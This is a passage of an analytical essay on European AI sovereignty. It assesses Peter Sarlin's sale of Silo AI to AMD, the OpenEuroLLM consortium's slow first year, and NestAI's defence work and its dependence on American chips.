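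Europe already has some bargaining power. In another speech, Lagarde said that the EU makes up a fifth of the global AI market and that leading American technology companies earn about a quarter of their revenue in Europe (The Brussels Times, *ECB chief warns shifting economy defies forecasts amid AI and trade turmoil*). The largest training runs cost close to a billion dollars, while running a finished model costs relatively little, so developers want to spread the training cost over as many customers as possible. This should make American companies reluctant to cut Europe off. But in June a government made the decision, and it does not lose the sales. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote *Europe 2031*, also told Science|Business that computing power may become so scarce that American providers have little reason to keep serving Europeans.

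The Commission says that expanding Europe's data centres will take €200 billion by 2036, mostly from private investors. Juijn says the big American cloud companies spend that much in one quarter of 2026. At that rate, Lagarde's €600 billion would cover about nine months of their spending. Lagarde also cited an estimate that self-sufficient chip supply chains in every major region would cost over $1 trillion up front and raise prices by 35% to 65%. Europe will therefore keep buying foreign chips, though the chips it already has will keep working if the supplier stops selling.

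### Moonshots, leverage or adoption

Sarlin told GOLD magazine that capital markets are global, which is why he expects private money to follow moonshots. This is plausible for a company that needs a hundred million euros, but less so for one that has to match American spending on data centres. Global capital also tends to bring foreign owners, which fits badly with his wish for European control.

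*Europe 2031* describes moonshots as worthwhile but unlikely to succeed, and argues for making Europe indispensable to others instead. It recommends heavy investment in energy, chips, data centres and robotics, and a coalition with countries such as Japan, South Korea and Canada that also hold important parts of the AI supply chain. Its disagreement with Sarlin is limited. Juijn would still fund some moonshots, such as models that learn how the physical world works, but thinks Europe should assume it has lost the contest over large language models. Sarlin has also given up on competing with general-purpose frontier models and prefers to focus on industries where Europe is strong.

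The scenario shows a weakness of leverage, which is that others will want to own an asset they cannot do without. Europe's best asset is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the most advanced chipmakers depend on, and in the story's last year the US government moves to seize control of it. Holding several such assets jointly with allies would make a seizure harder, but the allies would have to stand together when one of them came under pressure.

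The scenario's co-authors would also let American companies build data centres in Europe in return for guaranteed access. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron objects that such companies remain under American law, so they cannot honestly guarantee anything. The June suspension supports this objection, since Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers but had to cut them off the same day.

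Caudron, a Belgian writer on technology and geopolitics, wants Europe to concentrate on using AI well. He compares the most powerful models to a Ferrari in Paris, which is no help to someone planning the city's transport, and argues that last year's model is good enough for the vast majority of tasks. He is probably right about office work, but not about cybersecurity and defence, where users have to keep up with an opponent. He is also wrong to say that *Europe 2031* calls for joining the race for the best model. It says Europe is unlikely to compete in language models at all, and calls for computing power mostly to run AI and to use in bargaining. Caudron's own plan would also need a lot of computing power, because hospitals and tax offices would be running older models all day. To keep that work off American clouds, Europe would have to build many more data centres of its own.

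## Sarlin's own record: the AMD sale, OpenEuroLLM and NestAI

Sarlin wants Europeans to own and control their AI, yet in 2024 he sold Silo AI, which he had meant to make Europe's AI flagship, to the American chipmaker AMD. The sale does not refute his argument, since Europe could need its own AI companies even if every founder who said so sold theirs. It can show whether success at home is enough to keep such a company European, and his later ventures can show how much of his plan is practical. But one sale is not enough to establish what usually happens to European AI companies, or how Silo AI would have fared on its own.

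### The sale to AMD

On 10 July 2024, AMD (2024) announced that it had agreed to buy Silo AI for about $665 million in cash, or roughly $2.2 million for each of the company's 300 or so employees. Techzine's *AMD targets Europe with acquisition of Silo AI for 665 million* describes the deal mainly as a move against Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, and says more than half of Silo AI's experts had doctorates in the field.

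The two companies already knew each other well. Silo AI had trained Poro and Viking on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland with over 12,000 AMD chips, and had worked with LUMI's operator on software to make such training efficient. European governments and the EU paid for LUMI, so AMD was buying skills that public money had helped develop.

The sale was awkwardly timed, because on 13 June, less than four weeks before it was announced, Silo AI and the German developer Aleph Alpha had launched a partnership to bring "sovereign AI" to European industry. TNW's *European AI leaders Aleph Alpha and Silo ink deal* (2024) reported that Silo AI planned to cover every official EU language by the end of the year. On 21 June, Silo AI announced another partnership for models in all those languages, with Cyber Valley (2024), a German centre for AI research. Deals the size of the AMD sale usually take months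 to negotiate, so talks were probably already under way. Aleph Alpha later joined forces with the Canadian developer Cohere, according to Channel Post MEA's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha Join Forces to Deliver Secure, Customizable AI Solutions*, so both companies now have North American owners or partners.

In early 2025, Jennifer Schenker, the editor-in-chief of The Innovator, told Sarlin that her first reaction to the sale had been "Oh no another European company has been sold to the Americans."

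Sarlin answered that Silo AI did not have to sell and had not been looking for a buyer. This is plausible, because the company had been profitable since 2019, but it makes the objection harder to answer. Sarlin and many other European founders want better capital markets so that companies need not go to America for money. Silo AI sold to an American company without needing the money, so better capital markets alone would not have kept it European. Sarlin also told Schenker that Silo AI was never meant to grow explosively like a platform company. If so, it was not the kind of company he says Europe most lacks, and losing it hurts less than losing a company like Spotify would.

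His second reply was that Silo AI would keep its headquarters in Finland. It did, and its researchers still publish work on Finnish language models. But Sarlin told Schenker that the lab now also concentrates on making sure its clients "succeed on AMD compute platforms." Because AMD sells chips, AMD Silo AI now has a commercial interest in its answer when a Finnish manufacturer asks which chips to buy.

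Sarlin also told GOLD magazine that Silo AI would stick to its plans for European language models and could now work "at AMD scale." In November 2024, a few weeks before the deadline for covering all the official EU languages, Viking still covered only the Nordic ones. Poro 2, released the next year, covered only Finnish and English and took less computing power than Poro 34B. A separate consortium, EuroLLM, covered all 24 official EU languages with a large open model by early 2026. AMD's scale may well have helped Silo AI's industrial clients, but there is little sign that it helped the language models.

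AMD had said that Sarlin would continue to lead the team. Pulse 2.0's *Nokia And NestAI Secure €100 Million Investment To Advance European Physical AI* still lists him as chief executive of AMD Silo AI in November 2025, when he was already chairing NestAI. Reports that he had left as chief executive appeared in March 2026, about twenty months after the sale was announced. Founders often leave a buyer after a year or two, so his departure was not a betrayal. But whether his assurances about Finland and European languages are kept now depends on AMD's managers, who can change course without consulting anyone in Europe.

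The sale made Europe less sovereign if sovereignty requires ownership, but the loss is smaller if control is enough. Anyone who has downloaded Poro 34B or Viking can keep running it regardless of who owns Silo AI, though AMD now decides whether the team builds a successor.

If sovereignty means choice, the sale may even have helped. Shao reports that AMD's Mark Papermaster defines sovereignty in much this way. According to Techzine, Nvidia had nearly 98% of the data-centre market in 2024, and AMD was a cheaper supplier that might suit Europe well. A stronger AMD gives European buyers a real alternative. However, the same American export law covers both companies, so the choice between them protects buyers against high prices but not against export restrictions.

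Raluca Csernatoni, a researcher at the think tank Carnegie Europe, considers full self-sufficiency impractical. She is surely right about chips, and it would be silly to count every foreign tie as a failure. But her point is a weak defence of selling Silo AI, because Europe already had the company and it covered its own costs.

Sarlin's standard is who keeps the profit. Silo AI's owners, including its founders and the Swedish firm Altor, received $665 million. If that price was fair, it roughly matched the future profits they gave up, and Europe lost little by this standard. It lost more if Silo AI would have become far more valuable on its own, which nobody can know. Europe also lost a company that other European companies could have learned from and grown around, and the sale price does not compensate them. By Sarlin's other standard, that Europe should "own and control", the sale was a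 modest step backwards.

### Whether talent comes back

Sarlin's defence of American employers in Europe is stronger than his defence of American ownership. He told The Innovator that doctoral and postdoctoral posts are short, so young researchers are always looking for their next job and will look anywhere in the world. If the best job is in an American company's Paris office, they at least stay in Paris. After a year or two, he said, some give something back by starting companies such as Mistral AI or H Company, a French developer of AI agents.

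Arthur Mensch came to Mistral from Google DeepMind's Paris office, and his co-founders Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta. Several of H Company's founders had also worked at DeepMind. Yann LeCun, who ran Meta's AI research for years, is now executive chairman of AMI Labs in Paris. Sarlin went from AMD to NestAI and QuTwo. QuTwo is still risky, and AllMind's *Before quantum computing arrives, this startup wants enterprises already running on it* calls the company's market speculative and its near-term revenue unclear.

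But this list includes only people who came back, so it cannot show how many did not. A proper test would follow everyone who joined Google's or Meta's Paris lab in, say, 2018, and compare them with similar researchers who joined a European company or moved to California. Sarlin offers no such figures. In The54's *Europe Cannot Sleep Through the AI Revolution* (2026), an open letter to EU leaders, 59 European founders and scientists are gloomier. They write that Europeans trained in AI too often do their best work for foreign companies, and that too many start companies in the United States or move there when they need more money.

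The argument also fits Paris better than it fits Silo AI. Google and Meta created new research jobs when they opened labs in Paris, whereas AMD bought a company whose 300 jobs already existed in Helsinki. For the sale to help European talent in the same way, AMD would have to expand the lab substantially, or more of its staff would have to leave, as Sarlin did, and start companies nearby.

Sarlin has put his own money into keeping researchers in Finland. In January 2025, half a year after the AMD announcement, his foundation said it would fund 13 permanent professorships at Finnish universities and the Finnish branch of ELLIS, a European network of AI institutes. He reasons that a strong professor recruits a whole group and brings in research grants, which fund several more posts. If each professor built a group of eight, to use an illustrative number, the programme would support about a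 hundred researchers, or a third of Silo AI's staff at the time of the sale. The Finnish government added €40 million for the ELLIS institute.

It is too early to say whether this works. A doctorate takes about four years, so most of the new professors' students will not choose their next jobs until around 2030. Still, permanent posts directly address the problem of short contracts, and the 59 signatories independently ask for more institutes on the ELLIS model.

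### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM is a publicly funded attempt to do what Silo AI had promised to do as a company. Over 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres launched it in February 2025 under Sarlin and Jan Hajič, a computational linguist at Charles University in Prague. They set out to build a family of open models in Europe's languages for businesses and public services, according to TNW's *European AI alliance unveils LLM alternative to Silicon Valley and DeepSeek* (2025). They promised to publish the training data, the software and the tests, which would spare later developers the trouble Poro 2's developers had with Llama. Sarlin said the goal was a base that a bank or a maker of medical software could adapt and control, rather than a general-purpose chatbot.

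AMD Silo AI co-leads OpenEuroLLM, so an American-owned company has a leading role in an EU effort at AI sovereignty. That ownership matters less if the consortium publishes everything, because AMD could then neither keep the results for itself nor withdraw them.

Sarlin told TNW that OpenEuroLLM's budget was €52 million, while other reports put it at €37.4 million. The lower figure covers building the models, and the higher one apparently includes related work. The project also gets time on public supercomputers, which Sarlin thought might be worth more than the cash. Even so, €52 million split evenly among 20 organisations is only €2.6 million each for the whole project.

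Anastasia Stasenko, a co-founder of the French AI company Pleias, doubted that a consortium of over 20 organisations could be as focused as a single company. Sarlin thought the consortium would bring more focus, because it replaced "many small, fragmented projects" with one. Pooling money and supercomputer time makes a larger model possible, but the organisations still have to agree on what goes into it.

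The first year's results favour Stasenko. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), published in March, lists two sets of models, all with 2 billion parameters. One set consists of reference models for single languages, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The other consists of models for finding the best mix of languages, each trained on 4 trillion tokens. Each of these larger runs took about a quarter of the compute used to train the two-year-old Poro 34B. The consortium also helped produce an openly licensed training dataset that matches or beats strong datasets with more restrictive licences, and a large set of synthetic text for languages with little text of their own.

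This is sensible groundwork, since small experiments can help avoid expensive mistakes, but a Finnish software company cannot build much on a model with 2 billion parameters. The consortium planned to release a model with 8 billion "by next summer," followed by a larger one and new versions of Poro. The phrase comes from a March 2026 post, so it could mean the summer of 2026 or 2027. If it meant 2027, companies would wait almost two and a half years from the launch for a model about as large as the smaller Poro 2. AMD released an extended Poro 2 in August 2026, but it is built on Llama.

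EuroLLM is also a joint project of universities and companies, and it had a 22-billion-parameter model by early 2026, so size alone does not explain OpenEuroLLM's slow start. Limited computing power is part of the problem. OpenEuroLLM has secured time on four European supercomputers, but Hajič named the shortage of compute for the final models as a major remaining challenge.

Sarlin answers doubts about money by saying that building models does not take billions. EuroLLM is evidence for this if the aim is a model that writes good Finnish or Irish, but not if the aim is the best base for European companies, because it trails the American and Chinese models on knowledge. A company that can download a better base for free has little reason to choose the European one unless it needs to know exactly what went into the model.

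The 59 signatories would spend much more. In their letter, released on 18 November 2026, they asked for a dedicated AI allocation in the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034 but named no sum, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). They also asked for a single set of company rules across the EU, which Sarlin supported in the founders' petition he signed in 2024. Neither IO+'s article nor Stanciuc's *‘Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution’, 59 tech leaders warn* (2026) mentions Sarlin among the signatories, but both name only some of them.

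The signatories want the EU to direct its existing IT budgets towards European AI providers. Silo AI would clearly have qualified before July 2024, but as a Finnish lab with an American owner, it might not now. Officials would have to decide whether a provider's staff or its shareholders make it European.

Piotr Sankowski, a Polish computer scientist who helped start the initiative, goes further on fragmentation. In *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (Kostanic, 2026), he blames national silos and duplicated research networks for holding Europe back. Sarlin said something similar when he launched OpenEuroLLM, but Poro is itself a national model. It is also a partial exception to the title's claim, since the small Poro 2 kept up with a much larger Llama model in Finnish. A national model can apparently compete in its own language if it starts from a strong base, which at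 present usually means a foreign one. Paying 35 teams to collect good text and conversations in their own languages would be much easier to defend than training 35 separate base models from scratch, which would be wasteful.

### NestAI and its American chips

Sarlin found it easier to raise money for defence. NestAI began work in early 2025, and Finland's public funding agency helped pay for its first prototypes (Business Finland, *NestAI’s develops physical AI for unmanned systems*, 2025). That November, the Finnish network company Nokia and the state investment fund Tesi invested €100 million (Evertiq, *Nokia partners with NestAI; NestAI raises €100 million for physical AI development*, 2025). This is nearly twice OpenEuroLLM's budget for all of Europe's languages. NestAI also plans to hire more than 50 engineers and researchers in Sweden during 2027 (Evertiq, *Peter Sarlins försvarsbolag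 NestAI expanderar till Sverige*, 2026).

Sarlin said NestAI was founded to "safeguard Europe's sovereignty," in a statement carried by TelecomTV's *Nokia announces strategic partnership with, and investment in, NestAI*. NestAI's ownership makes that goal more credible than it was for Silo AI. A private equity firm like Altor invests to sell later, whereas a state fund can refuse a sale for political reasons. Finnish law also requires government approval before a foreign buyer takes a large stake in a defence company. Another sale like the one to AMD is therefore possible but much less likely.

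NestAI's customers have committed less than its investors have. On 30 June 2026, shortly before releasing its first models for drones and mission planning, NestAI signed a letter of intent with the Finnish Ministry of Defence and the Estonian Defence Forces. The Finnish Defence Forces' *Finland and Estonia Launch Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* (2026) describes the letter as a framework for sharing knowledge, training and joint development, with no financial commitments. This falls short of a purchase or even a field trial, but it could still be valuable because NestAI needs data from armed forces to keep improving its models.

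In July, Nokia (2026) quoted Sarlin as saying that the two companies were building "on technology that Europe develops and controls." That may be true of the software and the radio network, but NestAI relies on AMD for computing power. If Washington stopped AMD from selling to Finland, any servers that NestAI or the army already had there would keep working, and so would the models on them. But computing rented from an American provider could disappear within hours, as Anthropic's models did in June 2026. NestAI could then move its own model to other machines, which Anthropic's customers could not do with the models they used. However, adapting the model to another maker's chips takes work, and most of the alternatives are American too.

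Over a few years, the shortage would affect the army's drones more than its data centres. A server can run for five years or longer, while a drone at the front may last only a few flights, and every replacement needs its own chip. An army that lost 1,000 drones a month would need 24,000 spare chips to get through two years without new deliveries. It could stockpile them if they were cheap enough. QuTwo's work on compressing models could matter most here, because smaller models can run on simpler chips, which more companies make. STMicroelectronics and NXP, both European, already design chips for small AI models, but NestAI would have to show that its models can fly a drone on them.
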